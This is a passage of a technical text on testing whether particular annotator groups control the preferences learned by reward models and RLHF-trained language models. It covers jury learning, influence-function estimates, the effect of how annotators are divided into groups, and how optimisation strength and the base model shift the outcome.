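To change a group's answers, a tester first needs to know them, but most annotators judge only a few items. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict how each annotator would rate a comment that nobody had rated yet. They used 107,620 social media comments, each with toxicity ratings from five of 17,280 annotators. The model combined a language model's representation of the comment with learned representations of the annotator and the annotator's groups, much as a film service predicts what a customer will like.

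The developer then chooses a jury, for example six women and six men. The system repeatedly draws juries of annotators who fit that description, predicts each annotator's rating, averages the ratings within each jury, and reports the median jury's result. Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members as juries that reflected the dataset's makeup, and they changed 14% of the classifications.

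With jury learning, a tester can quickly simulate thousands of profiles without retraining, by reversing the predicted answers of every juror from group A and recalculating the result. The tester learns little about an ordinary reward model this way, however, because the simulation replaces the unknown effect of training with a rule that the developer chose. For example, if seven of 12 jurors come from A, each juror votes toxic or not toxic, and the majority decides, it follows without an experiment that A determines the verdict whenever its jurors agree. For an ordinary reward model, the predicted answers can fill gaps in the profile, but the tester still has to train on the completed labels to learn the verdict.

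Gordon and colleagues also describe counterfactual juries, the smallest changes to a jury's make-up that would reverse its decision. These change who votes rather than what the voters want, so they fall outside Arrow's definition, as does removing a group from the training data.

The predictions are also imprecise. On a scale from 0 to 4, they missed an annotator's rating by 0.62 on average, compared with 1.05 for a model that gave one prediction for everyone. This error is close to that of Fleisig and colleagues' method, and it can likewise give a closely divided group the wrong answer in the profile. The tester should check simulated answers against new labels from members of each group before relying on them, particularly on comparisons where the group appears to disagree with all the others.

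## Estimating a group's influence without retraining

Every test that changes the labels requires training at least one new model for each change. Influence functions, which the statistician Frank Hampel introduced in 1974, use a single trained model to estimate how it would differ if one label counted slightly less. Adding up these estimates for all of a group's labels approximates the effect of removing that group. This takes little compute, so it can help decide which groups to test first. But the approximation can fail for large groups, and even a perfect estimate wouldn't identify a dictator.

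### From one label to a whole group

Take a comparison c between responses y and y′, and let f be the gap between their scores, r(x, y) − r(x, y′). The estimated change in f from removing label i is

I_i(c) = ∇f · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_i,

which we can read from right to left:

1. ∇ℓ_i is the gradient of the label's loss. It shows how hard, and in what direction, the label pushes on the model's parameters.
2. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the total loss curves as the parameters move. Multiplying by its inverse turns the lost push into a movement of the parameters. If many other labels hold the parameters in place, the movement is small.
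3. ∇f shows how the score gap responds to the parameters, so the last multiplication turns their movement into a change in the gap.

For preference labels, the first part, the label's push, is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the annotator's choice. A label that contradicts a 99% confident prediction therefore pushes 99 times as hard as one that agrees with it.

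The estimate for group g is the sum over its labels, I_g(c) = Σ I_i(c). A negative value means the gap would shrink without the group, so its labels favour y. The tester can also estimate the effect of reversing the group's labels by treating each label as removed and its opposite as added.

The formula assumes that training has reached the minimum of a bowl-shaped loss, which isn't true of neural networks. With 42 million adjustable parameters, the Hessian would also have about 1.8 quadrillion entries, so methods for language models have to approximate its inverse.

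### Finding biased preference labels

*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a reward model built on Llama-3-8B, an open-weight language model. The researchers took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF and planted two biases. In one experiment they flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer responses, and in the other 4.17% to favour sycophantic responses, which flatter the user or agree too readily.

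To find the flipped labels, the researchers needed a small set of comparisons without the bias. For length bias, they used 2,629 comparisons in which the preferred response was both helpful and short. They then estimated how much each training label raised the model's loss on this set, and flagged the labels with the highest estimates.

A standard measure of such a detector is the probability that it ranks a random flipped label above a random unflipped one, where guessing scores 0.5. The influence method scored 0.8 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy, against about 0.6 for detectors that used the model's uncertainty or the distance between examples. At the same false alarm rate, it found more flipped labels than GPT-4o, by 5.3% for length and 14.8% for sycophancy.

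The method found errors in the original labels too. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspect labels to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 random ones.

The results depended on the comparison set. The detection score fell to 0.620 when Min and colleagues took the set from a different dataset. For annotator groups, the natural choice is a set of contested comparisons labelled with one group's preferences. Summing the influence of each group's labels on that set would estimate which groups' labels move the model towards those preferences and which move it away.

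Min and colleagues came close to this with two simulated annotators, Alice and Bob, who gave different weights to qualities such as correctness and brevity. Bob labelled 8,218 training comparisons and Alice labelled 432 test comparisons. The estimates showed which of Bob's labels most hurt the model's fit to Alice's preferences, and using them to adjust Bob's weights raised his agreement with her by 15.8%. This shows that the estimates carry information about whose priorities the labels reflect, but it does not show that they predict what a model trained without Bob's labels would do. Min and colleagues note that comparing the estimates with exact influence is infeasible at this scale.

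### Two votes out of 57,477

For a public leaderboard, such checks are easy because refitting the Bradley-Terry formula to votes is much quicker than training a language model. Huang and colleagues used influence functions to find the handful of votes that decided which model led Chatbot Arena. They then dropped those votes and refitted the scores exactly. Removing 2 of 57,477 votes changed which version of GPT-4 ranked first.

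In both votes, the second-place version lost to a model ranked below 40th. The formula gives these votes a large influence because the fitted scores made such losses very unlikely.

MT-bench, which uses 80 designed questions and expert annotators, was much more stable. Changing its leader took 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. MIT News, in *Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable*, gives 83 of 2,575 for an unnamed platform with expert annotators, probably an earlier count for the same benchmark. Huang and colleagues credit the experts and the careful questions, but the size of the lead also matters. They found that rankings were more fragile when scores were close, and Chatbot Arena's top two were versions of the same model.

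The two votes were pivotal, but the people who cast them were not dictators, because the same votes would not have changed the result if the gap had been slightly larger.

### Why large groups are harder

An influence function measures the effect of a tiny change and extrapolates it linearly, so it can be inaccurate for a group with a third of the labels. The error is easy to calculate for a prompt with only two responses, where the best-fitting gap is the logarithm of the ratio of labels for y to labels for y′. Suppose y has 70% of the labels, which gives a gap of 0.85, and a group that all chose y either leaves or switches to y′.

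| Group's share of labels | Gap if it leaves: estimated | Gap if it leaves: actual | Gap if it switches: estimated | Gap if it switches: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| 19% | 0.58 | 0.53 | −0.06 | 0.04 |
| 35% | 0.35 | 0.15 | −0.82 | −0.62 |
| 50% | 0.13 | −0.41 | −1.53 | −1.39 |

The estimate is nearly exact for a group with 1% of the labels, but for a group with half of them, it wrongly predicts that y would still win without the group. In this example, it understates the effect of a group leaving and overstates the effect of a group switching, so it wrongly predicts that a group with 19% of the labels could reverse the verdict by switching.

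*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) compared estimates with the results of actual retraining. The experiments used logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, on five datasets, and removed groups making up 0.25% to 25% of the training data. The estimates often had large errors and usually understated the effect. But they ranked the groups very well, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 between estimated and actual effects.

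Koh and colleagues also tested the real crowdworkers who wrote the examples in MultiNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation was lower, at 0.77 to 0.86, but still high enough to be useful. The number of examples a crowdworker wrote didn't predict their influence, and some crowdworkers improved the classifier on one genre of text but made it worse on another.

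They couldn't show that the ranking must be reliable, and on artificial data they built groups for which the estimate had the wrong sign. The estimate can fail because removing a group also changes the Hessian, since the group's labels had helped constrain the parameters. The Newton step takes more computation but recalculates the Hessian without the group. For the group with 50% of the labels in the table, it correctly predicts the reversal, with a gap of −0.58 after removal.

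This error should be worst for decisiveness by assignment. Suppose doctors supply 2% of all labels but 90% of those on a medical comparison. In the simplest case, where the doctors' labels are all identical and no other comparison affects the score gap, the Newton step multiplies the ordinary estimate by 1/(1 − 0.9), or ten. A tester who relied on the ordinary estimate could overlook the doctors' control over medical answers.

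*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) proposes a correction that takes less computation. It adjusts each label's estimate for how removing that label changes the Hessian, then adds up the adjusted estimates. In logistic regression, this was much more accurate than the ordinary method when 0.1% to 5% of the data was removed, especially when the model had about as many parameters as examples. But it helps little when a group is influential only because it is large. With thousands of labels on one comparison, removing any single label barely changes the Hessian, so the adjusted estimates would be almost the same as those in the table.

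### Evidence from language models

Koh and colleagues left open whether their findings hold for neural networks. The results in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) are discouraging. They trained two models with about 7 billion parameters on a mixture of harmful and harmless examples, then tried to trace harmful responses back to the harmful examples. When harmful examples made up 8% of the data, DataInf, the method that Min and colleagues build on, ranked a harmful example as the most influential only 7.3% of the time for one model and 10.0% for the other. Random guessing would succeed 8% of the time. The simpler method of looking for training examples with similar internal representations succeeded at least 96% of the time.

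Li and colleagues blame their poor results on errors in approximating the Hessian, uncertainty about whether training had converged, and a weak link between changes in parameters and changes in behaviour. However, they assumed that the harmful examples were the influential ones and didn't check this by removing individual examples. Similarity is also a poor substitute for influence here, since a label can resemble a test comparison without having changed the verdict. Min and colleagues may have got better results partly because they combined many comparisons, which averages out errors, while Li and colleagues traced one response at a time. A test for a dictator depends on individual verdicts, so it is closer to what Li and colleagues did.

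A newer method, *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), works backwards through every step of a training run to calculate exactly how the result depends on each example's weight, without approximating the Hessian. Ilyas and Engstrom tested it by removing random 1% subsets from the data used to train Gemma-2B, a small language model. MAGIC's predicted losses had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the actual losses, while earlier methods did no better than guessing.

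This accuracy takes a lot of computation. Each backward calculation takes about as much as training, and the basic method needs one for every prediction. With five annotator groups and 1,000 contested comparisons, it would need 1,000 backward calculations, while removing each group in turn would mean training only five new models. But Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, point out that one calculation can cover any weighted combination of predictions. A tester could therefore use a single calculation to estimate every group's effect on the average score gap. This would save the most computation when testing many individual annotators, since removing each of 500 annotators in turn would mean training 500 models. The average wouldn't show which verdicts reverse.

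Influence is a straight-line estimate, so the table contains errors even though each label's influence there is exact. A random 1% of the data contains roughly the same share of every group's labels, so accurately predicting the effect of removing it is only weak evidence that the method can predict the effect of removing one group entirely.

The best evidence for larger, related sets of examples comes from grammar. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, they set aside direct examples and removed the 60,000 remaining sentences with the highest influence scores. The retrained models lost more accuracy than models trained without 60,000 similar sentences chosen at random, for every pattern and all five starting models. The median difference was about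 12 percentage points. So influence scores can identify data that matter together, though Dai and colleagues don't treat them as direct predictions of retraining results. But their sets contained only high-scoring sentences, while an annotator group also includes many labels with little or opposite effect.

### Choosing which models to train

Estimates are accurate enough to decide which retraining experiments to run first. Suppose a developer has labels from 20 groups and can train only ten new models. For each contested comparison, the developer can divide each group's estimated effect by the score gap, then start by removing the groups for which this ratio most often exceeds a chosen cut-off. The cut-off should be well below 1, because in the table's example, removing a group reverses the verdict once its estimated effect reaches 67% of the gap. If y had 90% of the labels, 40% would be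 enough.

Estimates for different groups can also be added together, so the developer can check all 190 pairs without extra training. This helps when two groups agree and removing only one hides their influence. In the earlier example, A and B each had 35% of the labels and agreed against C, so removing either one left the verdict unchanged. The estimated effect of each is −0.5, and their sum of −1.0 is more than enough to close the gap of 0.85, so the estimate correctly identifies this pair as one to remove together.

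Before relying on the ranking, the developer should retrain without a few groups, including one with a small estimate, and compare the results. The developer should also retrain without any group that supplies nearly all the labels on some topic, whatever its estimate. Another option is unlearning, which means training the finished model further to forget a group's labels. *GUDA* (2026) uses unlearning to approximate retraining without a group for models that generate images. The result still estimates the effect of removing a group, so it has all the limits of removal as a test for a dictator.

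These estimates can't replace label-flip retraining for testing whether a group dictates. They describe the effects of small changes to the recorded profile, but a dictator must also prevail at profiles far from it. In the earlier example of united groups with 51%, 29% and 20% of the labels, the estimated effects of reversing each group's answers would be proportional to those shares, so they wouldn't reveal that the first group decides every verdict under pooled majority.

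The estimate covers only the reward model, so a developer who wants to know whether a group decides what users see still has to train the policy.

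## How the choice of groups changes the result

Every test so far starts with a fixed list of annotator groups. Arrow didn't need such a list because his voters were individual people. A tester has to choose the groups, and two testers who divide the same annotators differently can reach opposite conclusions about the same labels and model.

### One hundred annotators, three divisions

Suppose 60 of a developer's 100 annotators live in the north of a country and 40 in the south. On every disputed comparison, all the northerners choose one response and all the southerners choose the other. The model follows the majority of the pooled labels. Half the annotators are women, and 60% of each gender is northern.

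| Division | Groups | Disputes between groups | Dictator group |
|---|---|---|---|
| By region | North 60, south 40 | The north wins all of them | The north |
| By gender | Women 50, men 50 | There are none | None |
| By region, with the north halved | Northeast 30, northwest 30, south 40 | Both northern groups win all of them | None |

When the annotators are grouped by region, the north is a dictator because northerners are a majority and agree with each other. When they are grouped by gender, most women and most men always want what the north wants, so the two groups never disagree and the disagreement win rate is undefined. Neither gender is a dictator, because reversing every woman's labels would only produce a 50–50 tie.

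In the third division, the northeast and the northwest win every recorded dispute, but only because they agree with each other. If the northwest reversed its labels, it would join the south, and the northeast would lose by 70 to 30. All three groups, including the south, have a Banzhaf index of 1/2.

The definition concerns only what a group decides when its members agree, so any larger group that contains a dictator group is also a dictator. If everyone in the larger group agrees, so does everyone in the smaller one. Merging groups can therefore create a dictator but never remove one, while splitting groups can remove one but never create one. A single group of all 100 annotators is a dictator as long as the model follows unanimous preferences. So a claim that a dictator exists is stronger when the groups are small, and a claim that none exists is stronger when they are large.

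The division can also change the model itself, if the developer gives each group equal weight. Lerner and colleagues combined classifiers trained on different demographic groups in this way, and the combination predicted the judgements of intersecting groups better than one classifier trained on pooled labels. In the example, weighting the north and the south equally would produce a tie on every dispute, while weighting the three groups equally would give the north two votes out of three.

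### Groups defined by who agreed with the model

A tester who groups annotators by how often they agreed with the model will find a dominant group even when the answers are random. Suppose 100 annotators answer the same 20 comparisons by tossing a coin, and the model's verdicts are unrelated to their answers. The tester puts the 20 annotators who matched the model most often into one group and the other 80 into a second. By luck alone, members of the first group match the model about 65% of the time. Taking the group's majority answer magnifies this advantage. When the two groups' majorities disagree, the model's verdict matches the first group's about 98% of the time, but on new comparisons it would match only half the time.

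Few testers would do this openly, but cleaning the data can have a similar effect. In the chatbot safety dataset DICES-350, 19 of the 123 annotators were judged unreliable, and some studies leave them out. Excluding people who fail attention checks causes no circularity. But excluding annotators as unreliable because they often contradict the majority removes mostly dissenters, which makes the remaining annotators seem to win more often.

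### Groups that disagree internally

A group's majority can win every comparison while many of its members lose. In the gender division above, the majority of women and the majority of men win every comparison, but the 20 southern women and 20 southern men lose every dispute.

Real groups are often this divided. Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from five countries, to choose between chatbot responses that expressed different values, such as secular or traditional ones. In every country, people's average choices clustered around the middle, but a substantial share of participants leaned towards each combination of values. A model that matches what most French participants prefer may still go against the preferences of a large share of people in France.

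*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to check whether a group's members agree more with each other than with outsiders. It divides the agreement among members by the agreement between members and outsiders, after correcting both for chance, so a ratio above 1 means that members agree more with each other. In DICES-350, the ratio was 1.26 for white men but 0.54 for Asian women. Treating the Asian women as one voter would be misleading, because their majority preference describes few of them well. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) also found considerable variation both within and between groups of annotators who rated arguments.

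The tester should report the group's win rate, how united the group was, and how often each member won. If group A wins every dispute but always splits 55 to 45, its average member wins only 55% of the time. The losing 45% might be different people each time or the same people throughout. If they are the same people, A contains a smaller group that wins and another that loses, and the tester should examine the two separately on new comparisons.

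### How much demographics explain

Most research on this question concerns offensive or unsafe text and finds that demographics explain little of the disagreement between individuals. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed three datasets in which many people judged each text. No single attribute, such as age or region, explained more than 6.2% of the variation in people's judgements of the same text. Two annotators from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups.

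These figures don't rule out disagreement between groups. Suppose annotators label a text as offensive or not, and a share p of one group and q of the other call it offensive. The agreement rate for pairs from the same group, averaged over the two groups, then exceeds the rate for mixed pairs by exactly (p − q)². A gap of 3.1 points therefore corresponds to a typical difference of about 18 points between the groups' shares. If opinion is evenly divided overall, 59% of one group and 41% of the other might call the text offensive, so their majorities disagree. If 77% of all annotators give the same label, the same difference leaves the majorities in agreement. Annotators in the three datasets agreed 63–71% of the time, so many texts probably had a similarly clear overall majority.

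Wang and colleagues explain why differences between groups can be clear when differences between individuals are not. They treat each judgement as the sum of a baseline for the text, a shift shared by people of similar background, and a personal remainder with variance σ². When a model predicts the average judgement of n annotators, the remainder adds only σ²/n to its expected squared error, so it mostly averages out in large groups while the shared shift stays. When they gave language models the annotators' demographics, accuracy on individual judgements rose only from 58.7% to 58.9%, but the squared error for group averages fell from 0.263 to 0.230. A test for a dictator group compares group preferences, so the group results are more relevant to it than the individual ones.

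*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) uses a different measure, attributing 92% of the variance in sexism labels on tweets to the tweets themselves. Much of that variance is between plainly sexist tweets and plainly non-sexist ones, which give annotators little to disagree about. Only the remaining 8% can reflect disagreement between annotators, and demographics account for just part of it.

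Studies that predict individual judgements disagree about whether demographics help. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained a language model on 147,297 judgements by 2,614 annotators. Adding each annotator's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions slightly, but an identification number improved them much more. Neither helped for annotators absent from the training data. The gains from demographics came mainly from annotators with a unique combination of attributes, so the model was apparently recognising individuals rather than learning what their groups had in common.

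Fleisig and colleagues found the reverse. Demographics reduced their prediction error, but identification numbers didn't. When they combined demographics with survey answers, though, fewer than 9% of the profiles matched more than one annotator, so some of the gain from these profiles could come from recognising individuals.

In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) built a model that routes each prediction through sub-networks chosen partly by the annotator's demographics. On a large set of toxic comments, it had the lowest average error for every demographic group. On DICES-350, where demographics predicted little, a language model without this routing did better. The most predictive attribute was age in three datasets and race in the other two. The model also learned individual annotators' habits,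 and in four of the five datasets 85–92% of annotators appeared in both training and test data. The results therefore don't show how much demographics contributed by themselves.

Preferences between chatbots are closer to the labels used in preference training. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare 28 models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. Many models had nearly equal scores, so small differences in preference could move them several places. Still, a tester who divided annotators only by politics might miss a larger disagreement between age groups.

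Age doesn't matter for every task, though. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which compared models on marketing ideas, found that the models' ranking didn't change significantly with age or gender. In *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025), people chose the response altered to reduce harm 66.8% of the time, and their location, language and experience had no significant overall effect. A tester can't assume that a division that mattered in one dataset will matter in another.

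### Intersecting groups

Combining attributes can reveal disagreements that don't appear when each attribute is tested alone. In DICES-350, Prabhakaran and colleagues found no significant effect of gender by itself, but white men agreed with each other unusually often and white women unusually rarely. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) reports that combinations of attributes explain a substantial part of the variation between annotators, and more of it than single attributes do. A tester who looks at one attribute at a time could therefore miss a dominant group defined by a combination of attributes.

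Defining groups by combinations of attributes can produce many groups with few people in each. The toxic-comment data that Xu and colleagues used came from 17,172 annotators with 2,535 combinations of attributes, or about seven people per combination. If each combination took part in ten disputes and had an even chance of winning each one, two or three combinations would win all ten by chance. A tester who reported only those would seem to have found several dictators.

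If annotators are divided so finely that only one fits a particular combination of age, gender, race and education, the win rate for that combination is that person's win rate. Orlikowski and colleagues' results for new annotators suggest that this rate can't be generalised to other people with the same background. Prabhakaran and colleagues limited the combinations they examined to reduce the risk of searching until something looked significant.

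### Clusters of like-minded annotators

A tester can also group annotators who tend to give the same labels. In the opening example, this would recover the northern and southern groups even if nobody had recorded where the annotators lived.

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, formed clusters in three steps:

1. A language model wrote a short description of each annotator's values from some of their ratings.
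2. A second model predicted how a person with each description would rate other items.
3. An algorithm chose a few descriptions that together predicted everyone's ratings best, and assigned each annotator to the closest one.

They then tested the clusters on new annotators, using some of each person's ratings to assign them to a cluster and predicting the rest. On a larger version of DICES with 990 conversations, two clusters kept 60% of the predictive information in annotators' past ratings, and predicted better than grouping people by country. On a survey of American opinion, four clusters predicted better than self-described ideology. One of the survey clusters consisted almost entirely of conservatives, although the method had no access to demographics. The DICES clusters cut across every demographic group. They differed mainly in how readily people called something toxic, so a tester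 with only demographic data could have missed the main disagreement.

Sorensen and colleagues add an ethical argument for grouping people by values. It may be fairer to represent people by their values than by their background, because they can reflect on their values and decide which ones to endorse, whereas they don't choose where they are born.

Demographic groups have other advantages. A person's age or country is fixed before labelling starts, so nobody can choose the groups to suit the results. Developers also recruit by these attributes, and can change a group's share of the labels if they find a problem. Fleisig and colleagues argue that when a statement may harm a particular group, that group's members are usually the best judges of it, because they would bear the harm and know it from experience. Even Sorensen and colleagues recommend collecting demographic data to check whether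 a system treats groups unequally. But Oesterling and colleagues caution that findings for one kind of identity can contradict those for another, and that they don't show what any individual member values.

Clustering poses a particular problem for a dictator test because it groups annotators who agree with each other. If annotators form two clusters, everyone within a cluster agrees, and the labels are set by a pooled majority vote, the larger cluster will always be a dictator. The tester should therefore report the clusters' sizes with the result. Clustering also produces groups from random answers, as does sorting annotators by their agreement with the model.

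It makes sense to test both demographic groups and clusters. Testing demographic groups can show whether the model overrules southerners or older people, while testing clusters can show whether it overrules a point of view, whoever holds it. If one cluster decides the model's behaviour and its members come equally from every demographic group, changing the demographic mix of annotators may do little to reduce its control.

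### Testing a division fairly

The safeguards against these errors come from statistics and research on annotator disagreement, but nobody appears to have applied all of them to a test for dictator groups. The simplest is to write down the groups, the comparisons and the measure of success before looking at the model's verdicts. If the groups have to come from the data, the tester should form them from annotators' labels on one set of comparisons and test them on another. The coin-tossing group that won 98% of its disputes would fail this check.

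Random groups provide a baseline. Prabhakaran and colleagues shuffle the demographic profiles among the annotators while leaving each person's labels unchanged. This keeps every group the same size but fills it with random people. They repeat the shuffle many times, and the p-value is the share of shuffles that give a result at least as extreme as the real one. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* describes a 2023 experiment in which a model with separate layers for each group, such as each age group, did no better than one whose groups were shuffled at random.

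In the north-south example, a random group of 60 annotators has a northern majority in about 99% of shuffles. Its majority then matches every verdict, just as the north's does, so a perfect match with the model is weak evidence that a group of that size decides the model's behaviour. But the other 40 annotators take the opposite side in only about 3% of shuffles, which shows that the annotators really do divide by region. The gender groups never disagree, like most random groups. When the test involves retraining without a group, the same baseline requires retraining without random groups of annotators too, much like the random deletion of labels described earlier.

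Testing many groups also requires stronger evidence for each one. The Bonferroni correction, which Lerner and colleagues use, divides the accepted error rate by the number of tests. When only one group is tested, 59 straight wins are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that its loss rate is below 5%. Testing 20 groups raises the requirement to 117 straight wins per group, and testing all 2,535 combinations in the toxicity data raises it to 212. The correction is practical for large groups, but a combination with seven members may never have that many reliable comparisons.

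The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and counts the first k as significant. In Prabhakaran and colleagues' main results for DICES-350, 17 measurements were significant before this correction and two afterwards. Many more remained significant in their other dataset, which had over 4,000 annotators instead of 104.

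The tester should report every division tried, including those in which the groups never disagreed or no group dominated. A report on the 100 annotators would list all three rows of the opening table. The report should also state which attributes the dataset doesn't record. If the dataset records gender but not region, a test by gender will find no disputes, even though 40 people lose every dispute between regions.

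## When the base model, the instructions or the optimisation decides

A trained model can match one annotator group's preferences in every disagreement because it would have behaved that way whatever the annotators preferred. The base model may already have favoured the group's answers, the reward model may be unable to represent any other ranking, or the developer may have instructed annotators which response to choose. Optimising the policy also changes how much influence a given share of the labels has, so a group can appear to have little influence on the reward model but complete influence on the policy, or the reverse.

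### How optimisation magnifies a majority

Suppose a prompt has two responses, a and b, and 60% of the labels favour a. The best-fitting reward model scores a higher than b by ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.405. At the ideal optimum described earlier, each response's probability is proportional to its probability under the base model times exp(β r(y)), where a larger β means stronger optimisation. Training therefore multiplies the odds of a against b by exp(0.405β), or 1.5^β. The table shows how often the policy gives a, and the share of labels a would need to become the more likely answer if the base model gave b 95% of the time.

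| β | Policy gives a: even base model | Policy gives a: base model 95–5 for b | Labels a needs against the 95–5 base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 7% | 95% |
| 3 | 77% | 15% | 73% |
| 10 | 98% | 75% | 57% |
| 100 | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% | 51% |

With an even base model and β = 1, the policy reproduces the label shares, like a random dictatorship in which the majority has a weight of 0.6. At β = 10, the same labels and reward model produce the majority's answer 98% of the time. A bloc with 51% of the labels gets its answer 60% of the time at β = 10 and 98% at β = 100.

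These settings are ordinary. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that developers typically give the KL penalty a weight between 0.01 and 0.1, which corresponds to a β between 10 and 100. At β = 10, the model would give the answer preferred by an 80% majority 99.9999% of the time. Developers can soften the effect by stopping training early, but Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that this leaves the biased target in place.

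Both papers propose changing the penalty instead. Slocum and colleagues split it into two parts, one that keeps answers varied and one that keeps them close to the base model. With weights of 1 and 0.1, a 60% majority would get its answer 60% of the time with an even base model and 53% of the time with the 95–5 base model. In their experiments, settings between this and standard training worked best. They suggest that giving the majority extra weight can help when the disagreement is only random error.

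Some developers leave the policy unchanged and use the reward model to choose among its answers. In best-of-N selection, the model produces N answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. If the only possible responses are *a* and *b*, and *a* scores higher, the system returns *a* unless all N samples are *b*. A base model that produces *a* in 5% of samples therefore leads the system to return *a* 40% of the time with 10 samples and 96% of the time with 64. These figures are the same whether 51% or 99% of the labels favour *a*, because only the order of the scores matters. The majority therefore decides almost every output once N is large enough, provided the base model sometimes produces the answer it prefers.

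When there are more than two possible responses, stronger optimisation can make the policy favour the side that loses most comparisons. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that a few rare responses with very high rewards can reverse the direction in which training shifts behaviour. For example, suppose the base model gives cautious and frank answers equally often. All the cautious answers score 1, while 95% of the frank ones score 0 and the other 5% score 2. A random cautious answer therefore outscores a random frank one 95% of the time. At β = 1, the policy is cautious 67% of the time, but at β = 10 it is cautious less than 0.1% of the time, because nearly all the probability has moved to the few frank answers that score 2. The reward model would then agree with a group that prefers caution in 95% of these comparisons, even though the policy almost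 never gives a cautious answer.

### The base model's head start

In the 95–5 column of the table, the policy at β = 1 gives b 93% of the time, although 60% of the labels favour a. A tester who examined only the policy would conclude that the 40% minority had decided its behaviour, but training moved the model away from the minority's answer. Xiao and colleagues stress in their 2024 paper that this bias towards the base model persists even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly.

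The majority's answer becomes the more likely one only when β exceeds 7.3. The base model's probabilities for two whole responses can differ by much more than 95 to 5, because the probability of a long text is a product of many factors, one for each word or part of a word. If the base model makes b a million times more likely than a, β must exceed 34 for the same majority's answer to become the more likely one.

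The base model's confidence also limits how far training can move it. Shapira and colleagues prove that the change in how often a type of response appears is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is its frequency under the base model. This product is 0.25 for a base model split 50–50 and 0.0475 for one split 95–5, so when β is small, the same reward gap shifts the 95–5 model's probabilities only about a fifth as far.

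A tester can separate out the base model's contribution by comparing each response's probability before and after training. In the example, the odds of response *a* rise from 5:95 to about 7:93, the 1.5-fold increase that a 60% majority should produce at β = 1. Halpern and colleagues note that, under ideal conditions, ranking responses by this increase gives the same order as their Borda scores.

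The comparison is especially useful for direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model to examine. Its implicit reward is the log of the ratio between the trained model's and the original model's probabilities for a response, divided by β. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) warns that this measure is unreliable for responses that the original model gave very little probability. The base model's starting probabilities also matter most for those responses.

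### What reward models inherit from pretraining

The base model can influence the reward model too, because developers usually make a reward model by adapting an existing language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on language models from the Llama and Gemma families. They used the reward models to score the entries in the models' vocabularies as answers to 54 prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" On positive prompts like this one, Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based ones did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships, such as "friends", higher.

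In earlier work, a Gemma-based reward model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and a Llama-based one to variations of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma model, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. In further experiments, reducing the gap substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models based on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons.

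These results show that identical labels can produce different preferences, but one-word answers are a narrow test, and the results don't show how often the base model would reverse a dispute between annotator groups. If group A values achievement and group B values relationships, A might win more disputes on a Llama base and B more on a Gemma base, so a dictator group found with one base model might not be a dictator with another. Retraining on the same labels from another base model would show which verdicts depend on the choice of base model.

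### Rankings that a reward model cannot express

Many reward models turn each response into a list of numbers, called features, and combine them into a score. In the simplest case the features are fixed and the score is a weighted sum of them, which restricts the possible rankings. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives an example with three responses that have a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2. The score must rise or fall steadily as the feature increases, so the middle response can never come first. If the feature is length, the model can't reproduce the ranking of a group that likes medium-length answers best, even if that group supplies every label.

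Two responses with identical features always receive the same score, so no labels can separate them. Adding features can separate them but also exposes more disagreements. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that richer features can reveal more majority cycles, which no set of scores can represent. In the paper's experiments, the total error was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

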